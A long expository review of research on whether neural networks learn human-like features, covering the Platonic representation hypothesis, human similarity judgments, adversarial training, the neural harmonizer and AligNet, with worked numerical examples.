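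Now suppose the observations are the left and right halves of a photograph of a cow. If each half shows enough to identify the animal, any latent that accounts for everything the halves share must determine "cow". The same reasoning applies to the grass, if both halves show it, and even to the invisible pattern of 0.002 deviations in the earlier invented example, because half the pixels reveal the pattern nearly as well as all of them. So the theorem concerns which features a model must encode, not which of them a classifier will rely on. It also places no limit on how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be, so a network could determine a human concept but hold it in a form that nobody knows how to read.

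Latents that meet both conditions don't always exist, and some human concepts look like poor candidates. Unlike the concept of a tree, which depends mostly on trees, the concept of justice probably also depends on human social instincts and history. A learner that studied only the rest of the world might never form it. Even colour categories differ between languages, although their speakers have much the same eyes and brains. A model trained on human writing can learn from what people say about justice, but then people have in a sense taught it the concept. *Natural Abstractions* also criticises the research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

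### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks with different training objectives and different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

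"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three pressures that would make different networks learn similar representations. The first is the number of tasks, since fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. A network that only separates cows from camels can use the colour of the ground, but one that must also name the plants, find the animals' legs and guess the season needs much more information. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to compute it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. Many functions fit the same data, and deep networks tend to settle on simple ones. This tendency is supposedly stronger in larger networks.

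I think the simplicity bias can favor shortcuts as well as work against them, since greenness is simpler to compute than the shape of a cow. Networks could therefore agree on a feature that people would reject, so most of the case against shortcuts has to rest on the number of tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for one purpose may use shortcuts, or even representations "detached from reality", so the cow and camel classifier is not a counterexample to their hypothesis.

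They also prove convergence for a simplified world made of discrete events. A contrastive learner in this world learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. For certain learners of this kind, the best solution gives each pair a similarity equal, up to a constant, to its pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

Suppose a and b each occur in 10% of time windows. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1% of windows and the PMI would be 0. If they occur together in 5%, the ratio is 0.05/0.01 = 5 and the PMI is ln 5 = 1.61. When every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures as in text, so both learners arrive at the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences each leave things out, and the proof doesn't cover such cases. For example, a reviewer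 of the paper asked how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

In a small test, Huh and colleagues computed how similar colours are from how often they occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs, and compared the result with colour similarities from language models. Both roughly matched the similarities people perceive, though nobody had supplied human judgments of colour.

In their larger tests, Huh and colleagues compared models with other models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, and better language models were more similar to vision models. To measure similarity, they found each item's nearest neighbours in both representations and computed the share in common. Between language and vision models, this score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The test used ten neighbours among 1,024 image and caption pairs, so the two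 models shared at most 1.6 of the ten on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. More detailed captions raised the score, so missing information probably explains part of the gap.

Even full agreement between models wouldn't show that they agree with people. Huh and colleagues mention that models might also agree with each other because researchers often try to build systems that resemble human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

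### Is the convergence real?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity between models' representations give larger models higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Wider models describe each input with more numbers, which produces more chance agreement when the sample is limited. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so having more pairs to compare raises the best score by chance.

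To correct the score, they repeatedly shuffle the data so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, recompute the score each time, and use roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, τ, as the new zero. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. For example, if the raw score is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. When the reported score is the highest across all layers, they also take the highest score across all layers in each shuffle.

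Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So as models improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs are close neighbours, but there is much less evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement. They don't agree on the distances between neighbours. Some correlation remains in the corrected CKA scores, but Gröger and colleagues see no systematic increase with scale. They regard their result as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation.

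A random triplet from the 1,854 objects in the human data has at most about a 3% chance of containing an object that is among another's ten nearest neighbours. So two networks could have the same ten nearest neighbours for every object and still give different answers to most of the questions in the odd-one-out task.

Other critics doubt that the hypothesis is clear enough to test. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to, and that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the nearest-neighbour measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations of different kinds of data align, but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises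 the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state occurs both for cows and for horses seen on a dark night, it could be a representation of cows that is sometimes mistaken, or a correct representation of "cow or horse in the dark". Measures based on covariance can't distinguish between these. They also can't show whether two networks that respond alike to cows in pastures have both learned about cows or both learned about pastures.

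### Do language models sort things as people do?

Direct comparisons with people avoid some of these difficulties. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open-weight language models, most with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 of the 1,854 objects and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects, such as a banjo and a car, is more similar to a third. They used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, with objects the model judged similar close together. They then rotated and rescaled this space to fit the one derived from the human odd-one-out choices (Procrustes alignment) and measured how much of the variation in the human space it explained.

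Larger models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between parameter count and the match. But larger models also tend to differ in other ways, and in a regression that included all the properties, parameter count had no additional predictive value. The strongest predictor was instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. Greater width in some internal layers and the ability to take in longer text also predicted a better match. The abstract lists the size of the attention heads, another internal component, among the strongest predictors, but the regression doesn't support that. Training on images as well as text predicted a slightly worse match, though few models had such training.

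GPT-5.4 scored 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but matched human similarity judgments less well than some open models with much lower scores. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well. It learns from which words occur near each other, so its result fits the idea that these word patterns already contain much of the structure in those judgments.

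The effect of instruction tuning is harder to interpret. Studdiford and colleagues questioned the models in words so that people and models would take comparable tests. A model that follows instructions poorly may therefore answer erratically even if its representation is human-like, and instruction tuning may improve the answers more than the representation. The match with people correlated with scores on a test of instruction following (0.68), but slightly more with scores on tests of broad knowledge and reasoning. Instruction tuning also uses responses that people approved, so these models had learned from people, though not about which objects are similar.

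### Rocks

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, looked at the individual features using 360 photographs of rocks. People in earlier studies had compared the rocks and rated them for properties such as lightness, grain size and shininess. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of photographs from 1 to 9. Two other kinds of vision network can't answer questions, so Sanders and colleagues computed distances between their representations instead. One was a version of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and the other was ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier.

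They turned each set of similarities into an eight-dimensional space and aligned it with eight human dimensions. They also used each space to predict how human learners had sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. The predictions came from a standard psychological model of categorisation, in which people assign a new item to the category whose known examples it most resembles.

| Source of the similarities | Average correlation with human dimensions | Correlation on red–green hue | Variance in human sorting explained |
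|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |
| Human ratings | – | – | 83.5% |

The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted human sorting better than the space built from human ratings. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models in effect supplied a less noisy version of the same judgments. The comparison with ResNet-50 also mixes two differences, because the vision-language models processed both rocks at once and produced a judgment, while ResNet-50 processed each rock separately.

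GPT-4o's low correlation for hue is partly a result of the method. When Sanders and colleagues gave its space ten dimensions before aligning it with the eight human dimensions, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The information about hue was spread over dimensions that the smaller space had left out.

### The case against

In vision, better models often don't match people more closely, as they should if human-like features came with general improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared vision networks with people on odd-one-out judgments and found that the training data and objective strongly affected the match, while size and architecture had little effect. Studdiford and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Thomas Fel and colleagues as evidence that optimising for benchmark accuracy alone isn't enough to make models fail in the ways people do. Sanders and colleagues mention an older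 finding that networks trained on ImageNet relied on texture where people relied more on shape.

These findings count against the simple rule that scale makes models human-like. They count less against the view of Huh and colleagues, who expect systems that do well on many tasks to converge, because an ImageNet classifier can keep improving at its one task by means that people don't use. The language-model results don't support the simple rule either, since the number of parameters explained nothing once the regression included the other properties.

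### Comparing a representation as it stands, or after fitting

The two sides also often measure different things. Researchers can take a network's representation as it stands, or they can first fit a transformation to human judgments and then test it on new ones. A small invented example shows how far the results can differ. Let a network describe each picture by two numbers, one for greenness and one for the animal:

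- cow on grass: (3, 1)
- cow on sand: (−3, 1)
- camel on sand: (−3, −1)

We can measure the similarity of two pictures by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. The two pictures on sand have a similarity of 9 − 1 = 8, the two cows −9 + 1 = −8, and the remaining pair −9 − 1 = −10, so the network's odd one out is the cow on grass. If we multiply greenness by 0.1, the two cows have a similarity of 0.91 and the two pictures on sand −0.91, so the odd one out becomes the camel, which most people would probably choose. The network already encoded the animal but gave it too little weight. The score as it stands reflects that weighting, while the fitted score reflects how well the network could do with a different one.

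One common fitting method goes well beyond changing weights and can replace each of a network's p features with any weighted mixture of all of them, which requires fitting p × p numbers. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this method on 20 vision models in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. With this much freedom, several models predicted human odd-one-out choices nearly as well as the noise ceiling allows, and no single model was significantly better than the others.

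The researchers tested whether the model that best predicts human choices is the right one, using simulations in which they knew the right model. They first fitted each model to 4.5 million human judgments and adjusted the randomness of its choices to match the disagreement between people. They then generated artificial choices from one model, fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked whether the model that generated the choices was best at predicting new ones. They ran 600 of these tests for each amount of data.

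With thousands of triplets, the right model won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. With 100,000 it won less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80%. One version of CLIP was the usual false winner. Limiting every model to 500 features didn't help, so the errors aren't simply due to some models having more numbers to adjust. Avitan and Golan found that fitting moved all the models towards the human arrangement, making them more alike. The models that moved furthest tended to produce choices that other models could predict at least as well.

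Stricter comparisons identified the right model more often but predicted human choices less well. Real studies are also harder than these simulations, because the human mind, which produced the data, isn't among the candidate models. A high score after fitting therefore shows that one can derive human-like judgments from a network, but not that the network itself organises things as people do.

The gaps also shrink in the rock study when the categorisation model is more flexible. In the table above, that model had only three adjustable numbers, none of them a weight on a particular dimension, and GPT-4o led ResNet-50 by 34.5 percentage points. When Sanders and colleagues added five dimensions rated by people and gave each dimension its own weight, GPT-4o reached 92.8% and ResNet-50 84.0%. GPT-4o's lead over the human-derived space fell from 6 points to 0.7. GPT-4o's result in the stricter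 test, with three adjustable numbers, is better evidence for human-like features than either of the later figures.

### If the feature is already there

Where human-like features emerge on their own, a teacher only has to pick out the right feature instead of building it. That could take very little data. If a model has 1,000 candidate features and each labelled example rules out half of those that remain, ten examples are enough. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that children, who can learn a new word from a handful of examples, must have done nearly all the work of identifying what it might refer to before they hear it.

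However, the examples must distinguish between the candidate features, and photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand don't distinguish the animal from the background. Even examples that do separate the features may not be enough if the model strongly favours the wrong one, as often happened in the language-model contests in the last section. Selection also requires that the model has the feature and that someone can recognise it. The model may lack a concept that depends on human history, and it may have useful features that people have no concept for.

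## Can training restrict a model to features that people can see?

When labelled examples aren't enough to make a network use the right feature, engineers can change the loss so that it increases when the network relies on the wrong one. Engineers have to supply information about people to do this, such as which changes to a picture people can't see, which parts of it they look at, or which features they would reject.

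### Adversarial training

Adversarial training encodes one assumption about people: if nobody can see a change to a picture, the change shouldn't affect the answer. Ilyas and colleagues write its loss as

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L_θ(x + δ, y)].

Here θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers and L_θ for its ordinary loss, while Δ(x) is again the set of allowed changes. An adversary picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible, and training picks the network that does best against that adversary. One training step goes like this:

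1. For each picture in a small batch, compute how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
2. Move all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the limit ε, shrink it back to the limit. Repeat this several times.
3. Adjust the network to lower its loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.

People only choose Δ(x) and decide to keep the label, but this is enough to change which features the network uses. For example, suppose each picture has two features. The visible one averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the invisible one averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats. The classifier multiplies the visible feature by 0.25 and the invisible one by 10, adds the results, and answers "dog" if the total is positive. A typical dog, (1, 0.1), therefore scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

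An adversary who can make a change of size 0.2 applies nearly all of it to the heavily weighted feature. The dog becomes (0.995, −0.1) and its score falls to −0.75. In a simple classifier like this one, training on a dog adds a small multiple of the dog's feature values to the weights. Training on the original dog would have raised both weights, but training on the altered dog raises the weight on the visible feature and lowers the weight on the invisible one.

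### What the robust classifier learns, and what it gives up

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the end result of this process for simplified data, in which each feature follows a normal distribution around its class average. If the features vary independently, the best ordinary classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. Suppose the visible feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 4, and the invisible one has an average of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The weights are then 1/4 = 0.25 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, as in the example.

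Their Theorem 2 gives the robust classifier. It learns the true averages, but in place of each variance σ² it uses

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4).

The quantity 1/λ grows with the size of the changes the adversary can make, though the theorem fixes it only up to constant factors. At 1/λ = 0 the formula returns the true variance. With 1/λ = 1, chosen for illustration, the visible feature's variance becomes 2 + 1 + √8 = 5.83, and the invisible one's becomes 0.005 + 1 + 0.100 = 1.105. The first is about one and a half times its true value and the second about 110 times. The rest follows from these numbers:

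| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the visible feature | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Weight on the invisible feature | 10 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 86.8% | 70.1% |
| Accuracy against changes of size 0.2 | 25.1% | 66.0% |

The robust classifier barely uses the invisible feature. A classifier that didn't use it at all would score 69.1% on unaltered pictures. Robustness lowers accuracy on these pictures by almost 17 percentage points because the invisible feature does predict the label.

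Robust training discounts the feature that varies least, because a small change in the input is large compared with that feature's natural variation. It doesn't identify which features people can see, so it would also discount a faint marking that an expert can see and uses to tell two species apart. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe robust training as a prior, meaning an assumption engineers impose about which features to use. They also note that the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. For some similar data, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it.

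Their Theorem 1 traces the vulnerability to a mismatch in how distance is measured. The adversary treats changes of the same size equally in every direction, while the classifier in effect measures each change against the feature's variance. If the adversary faces a penalty C for larger changes, the extra loss from an attack is the sum of (1 + 1/(Cσ² − 1))² over the features, minus the number of features. With C = 200, two features with variances of 4 and 0.01 have an extra loss of 3.00. Splitting the same total variance evenly, at 2.005 each, reduces it to 0.01. The theorem proves that an even split is always the least vulnerable for a given total variance.

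Theorem 3 concerns a classifier's gradient, the direction of change in the input that raises its score fastest. An image network's gradient can be displayed as a picture. In the example, the ordinary classifier's gradient lies 83° away from the line that joins the average cat to the average dog, and the robust classifier's lies 22° away. The theorem proves this kind of improvement only for the least favourable class averages. It offers an explanation for an earlier observation by Dimitris Tsipras and others that the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. For example, raising such a network's "dog" score requires making the picture look more like a dog.

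### Do people and robust networks ignore the same things?

A network can also ignore differences that people would notice, giving the same representation to two pictures that look nothing alike. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues tested for this in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021). They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a network represented the result in nearly the same way as a real photograph. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. The table gives the share of results that people matched to the photograph and each network's accuracy on normal pictures.

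| Network and dataset | Matched, ordinary training | Matched, adversarial training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 80.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 38.8% | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 5.3% | 99.5% | 76.1% | 62.8% |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.0% | 95.5% | 73.4% | 56.8% |

For ordinary networks, the results still looked like noise to nearly everyone. Adversarial training made a very large difference, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 17 points.

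To compare more training methods, Nanda and colleagues replaced the human judges with LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two pictures look. LPIPS gave lower scores than people did but ranked the networks similarly. Ordinary networks gained nothing from stronger hand-designed alterations to the training pictures, such as flips, blurring and colour changes, while some adversarially trained networks gained a lot. On CIFAR-10, the best results, at least early and midway through training, came from a network that learned without labels by recognising altered copies of the same picture. It achieved them when the alterations included adversarial ones.

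They also credit residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The evidence is mixed. VGG16 has no such connections and did badly on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it did about as well as the ResNets, which have them.

The scores depend heavily on how one searches for the matching picture. When the search favoured smooth, natural-looking pictures, as some earlier researchers had done, the LPIPS scores of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks rose from 0% to between 21% and 27%, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. When Nanda and colleagues searched for pictures that look as unlike the photograph as possible, the score of the adversarially trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 63% to 0.3%, and no network scored above 14%. Part of this drop could come from fooling LPIPS, which is built on a neural network, but the examples they print look nothing like the photographs.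 Adversarial training therefore makes the differences a network typically misses more like the ones people miss, but the network still misses some that are obvious to people.

### Telling the network where to look

Adversarial training does little to stop a network from using the grass behind a cow to recognize the cow, because the grass is a robust feature. A more direct approach is to collect data on which parts of a picture people use and train the network to use the same parts.

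*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from an online game called ClickMe to map which parts of a picture people consider important. A player uncovers parts of a photograph, and a neural network tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. The maps show how likely players are to select each pixel. They cover 196,499 ImageNet pictures and tend to highlight animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

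A network's map was the gradient of its output with respect to each pixel. The network's score was the rank correlation between that map and the players' map, divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the players. A score of 100% means that a network agrees with people as much as they agree with each other.

None of the 84 existing networks came close. The best, DenseNet121, scored 38%. The most accurate on ImageNet, a ConvNeXt at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy. As a control, Fel and colleagues predicted the average of all the human maps for every picture. That average mostly marks the centre of the picture, and only half of the networks beat it.

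Among the more accurate networks, maps became less human-like as accuracy rose. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that this trade-off persists when the maps are shrunk by a factor of 16, so fine detail alone doesn't explain it. Fel and colleagues suggest that the best networks may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, but they also consider that these networks may have found better features than the ones people use.

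Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a term for the mismatch between the maps to the usual loss:

λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + classification loss + λ₂ · Σ θ².

g is the network's map and φ is the human map. Pᵢ produces a series of smaller and blurrier copies of each map, so the maps have to agree in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales each map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the extra terms count.

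Suppose a picture has four regions: face, body, grass and sky. The human map is (0.9, 0.3, 0, 0) and the network's is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0). After rescaling and setting negative values to zero, they become (1.63, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1.60, 0), which are 2.29 apart. Training can reduce this distance by making the output depend more on the face and less on the grass. If the network's map were (9, 3, 0, 0), the distance would be zero, because only the regions' relative importance counts. For pictures without a human map, training uses only the classification loss.

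Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way. One was a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. Its agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy rose by 4%. Two other networks improved similarly, and the fourth gained a lot of agreement but little accuracy. In these tests, unlike with adversarial training, accuracy didn't fall when features became more human-like.

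Matching the maps might not stop a network from using features that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods which make a network's explanations look sensible can hide features that the network uses. The harmonizer changes the network and not just the explanation, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to a picture. A network's gradient could match the map for every training picture, and the network could still make mistakes when someone replaces the whole background.

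One of Fel and colleagues' experiments makes this less likely. They showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture contained an animal. They then ran the same test on the networks. The harmonized transformer's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels much as people's did, although the loss had no term for matching people's accuracy. A test with swapped backgrounds, like the one with Waterbirds, would settle the question more directly.

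### Attacks on harmonized networks

In *Adversarial Alignment*, some of the same researchers (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) later attacked 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures each. They measured the size of the smallest change that altered each answer and whether the change fell on the regions that ClickMe players considered important.

Attacks on more accurate networks needed larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70), but those changes fell less on the important regions (−0.53). The correlation between the attacks and the human maps was −0.15 for the most accurate network (89.57%), so the attacks tended to fall outside the regions people look at. The correlation was 0.38 for a network with 78.98% accuracy.

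Attacks on harmonized networks matched the human maps better than attacks on any other network. For example, an attack that fooled a harmonized network about a photograph of a monkey distorted only the monkey's face. A harmonized ResNet50 withstood changes averaging 14.69 in size, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but was 14% more accurate on normal pictures. Linsley and colleagues argue that attacks on the face are less dangerous because people would notice them or be confused by them too. That helps only if a person looks at the picture, since a system that sorts photographs without human review makes the same mistake wherever the change falls.

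The results also call for caution because the main attack follows the network's gradients, which the harmonizer trains, and took only three steps per attempt. A network can resist this kind of attack because its gradients have become uninformative, while other attacks still succeed. Linsley and colleagues found a similar pattern with another gradient-based attack and, in a very small test, with a slower and stronger one.

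It is also unclear how well the method works with the best networks. Linsley and colleagues harmonized 14 networks, with accuracies between 69.3% and 78.6%, and didn't try any that were pretrained on collections larger than ImageNet. In one design, raising the weight on the human maps tenfold increased agreement from 45.3% to 59.0% and lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 78.1%, so the trade-off was mild in that case.

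### Naming the features to avoid

Researchers can also specify which features a network shouldn't use, rather than marking the ones it should. In *Toward Learning Human-aligned Cross-domain Robust Models by Countering Misaligned Features*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) imagine two rules that both label every training picture correctly. For example, the human-aligned rule might use the animal, and the misaligned rule the ground. The rules give different labels only on new data, such as pictures of cows on a beach.

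They define c(θ) as the share of training pictures that a model gets right but would get wrong under some change to the misaligned features. Under their assumptions, with high probability,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + c(θ) + φ,

where φ is a statistical term that shrinks as the training set grows. If a classifier gets 3% of its training pictures wrong, and a different background would flip its answer on another 40%, the bound is 43% plus φ. With a million candidate classifiers, 10,000 pictures and 95% confidence, φ is about 3 percentage points.

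To make c(θ) small, Wang and colleagues train on the worst version of each picture:

min over θ of the average of [max over z in Q(x) of L(θ(z), y)],

where Q(x) contains every version of x with its misaligned features altered. This has the same form as adversarial training. If the misaligned features are invisible pixel patterns, it is adversarial training, and if they are backgrounds, the adversary searches for the worst background. In two small experiments, one on artificial data and one on handwritten digits under attack, c(θ) often gave a closer estimate of the error on new data than a standard measure of how much the training and test data differ.

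Wang and colleagues accept that someone has to know which features are misaligned. That person also needs to be able to alter those features without altering the ones people use. Backgrounds are fairly easy to separate from animals, but texture is harder, because an adversary who could change a dog's texture without limit could paint a dolphin over the dog.

Another assumption is that whenever a model is right, it has learned one of the two rules for that picture. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks trained on Waterbirds roughly add a score for the bird to a score for the background, so some correct answers may require both scores.

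When nobody can list the misaligned features, engineers sometimes guess at them from the model's mistakes. One such method is "just train twice", which Wang and colleagues fit into their framework. It trains a model, finds the training pictures the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. This works if the mistakes are mostly pictures where the shortcut fails, such as cows on sand. It can't help if the shortcut never fails in the training data, because then no mistake reveals it.

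### Are more human-like networks more robust?

The min-max method used in adversarial training works with any set of changes that someone can specify and search, as Wang and colleagues' version of the loss shows. Critics usually object that adversarial training covers only small pixel changes, while people also ignore changes in lighting, viewpoint and background. That objection applies to the choice of changes, not to the method. But nobody can write down the full set of changes that people ignore.

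People aren't perfectly robust either. Linsley and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks designed for networks also influenced people who saw the pictures only briefly, and others in which people could guess how a network would label an apparently meaningless image. They also cite work suggesting that such similarities depend on which pictures the experimenters choose. So "changes people cannot see" is an approximation, and which changes qualify probably depends on how long a person looks. Because people react to some small changes, a network that never did would be more robust than a person without being more humanlike.

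If robustness and human-likeness generally went together, training for one would also produce the other. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) looked for such a link in 118 vision networks. They compared each network's robustness with its scores on 106 measures from Brain-Score, a public collection of tests of how well a network predicts recordings from the visual cortex of primates, how closely its behaviour matches people's, and how well it performs on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. To measure robustness, they attacked each network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, not all of which rely on gradients. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step on the 256-step scale.

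The averages for the three groups predicted robustness only weakly. Similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% (about 0.27), and the link was statistically significant only at the weakest attack strength. Engineering performance explained up to 27% (about 0.52).

The correlations for individual measures varied much more. Many behavioural measures correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks, so networks that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be easier to fool. The six measures with the strongest positive correlations all concerned texture. Some of these compare networks' responses to textures with the brain's. Others use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and give higher scores to networks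 that identify the object by its shape.

Hoak and colleagues computed 318 correlations, so about 16 would look significant at the usual 5% level even if there were no real links. But six measures of the same kind would be unlikely to stand out by chance. The study is also relevant to earlier claims that imitating the brain makes networks robust. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven networks whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack couldn't run properly on them. They suspect that this stage interferes with gradients and that earlier tests therefore overestimated how robust these networks were.

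A correlation across existing networks can't show that becoming more human-like makes a network harder to fool. Shape tends to survive small pixel changes better than fine texture does, so a network that relies on shape should do fairly well under attack, whether or not it resembles people in other ways.

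## Can a model be taught what people find similar?

The methods in the last section need someone to specify which changes to ignore, which regions count or which features to avoid, and people often can't. But most people who see a fox, a starfish and a cat will say the starfish is the odd one out, without having to work out whether they went by the fur or the legs. Their choice still depends on the features they used, so a large collection of such choices might teach a network those features without anyone naming them.

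In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) report that most vision models choose the cat instead, because they rely more on superficial features such as texture and background colour.

### From a choice to a training signal

Suppose a network gives the fox and the starfish a similarity of 2, the fox and the cat 1, and the starfish and the cat 0.5. Raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total turns these into probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%. The most similar pair leaves out the cat, so the network gives the cat a 63% chance of being the odd one out and the starfish only 23%.

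If a person chose the starfish, the loss is about 1.46, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that answer. Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity between the fox and the cat and lowering the other two similarities, mainly the one between the fox and the starfish. The network could do this by giving more weight to fur or less weight to the background. It takes many triplets with different pictures to determine which.

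This loss treats a narrow majority the same as a unanimous answer. An alternative is to train on the share of people who would give each answer, using the loss Σ p · log(p/q), where p is the share for each answer and q is the network's probability for it. If people split 50/30/20, the loss is zero only when the network also gives 50/30/20.

Researchers first used similarity judgments to compare networks with people. According to the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a 2018 study by Peterson and colleagues found that similarities computed from networks' final layers correlated with people's judgments. Researchers later used the judgments to change the networks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that naive transformations towards human judgments made networks worse at other tasks. A 2023 method called gLocal avoided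 this by changing the overall arrangement of pictures while preserving the local structure around each one.

### How AligNet works

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, developed a larger-scale method called AligNet, which *Nature* published in November 2025. Its human data come from THINGS, the collection of 4.70 million odd-one-out judgments on 1,854 objects described earlier. Each object has only one picture, so all those judgments concern just 1,854 pictures. AligNet uses them in three steps:

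1. Build a "teacher" that imitates people. The starting point is SigLIP-So400m, a network that learned to match pictures with captions and describes each picture x by 1,152 numbers. The researchers froze this network and fitted a small adapter on top, x′ = Wx + b, where W is a 1,152 × 1,152 table of weights. A penalty keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that each picture mostly keeps its nearest neighbours. A separate statistical model, fitted to the THINGS judgments, estimated how people would divide between the three answers, and the adapter learned to match those estimates.
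2. Generate judgments. The researchers sorted the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures into clusters that the teacher represents similarly. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for the three possible answers.
3. Train the "students". These were existing networks, including ordinary ImageNet classifiers, a captioning network called CapPa, and DINOv1 and DINOv2, which had learned from pictures without labels. Training adjusted all of a student's weights to match the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.

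The adapter raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.24% to 61.7%, against a noise ceiling that the researchers put at 66.67%.

Lampinen and Greff say that large networks trained directly on the human judgments immediately overfit to such a small set of pictures and lose many of their earlier skills. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried direct training on two networks with many different settings. In almost all cases, it lowered one-shot accuracy on ImageNet (accuracy when given one labelled example per class). AligNet also produced higher agreement with people on THINGS itself than direct training did.

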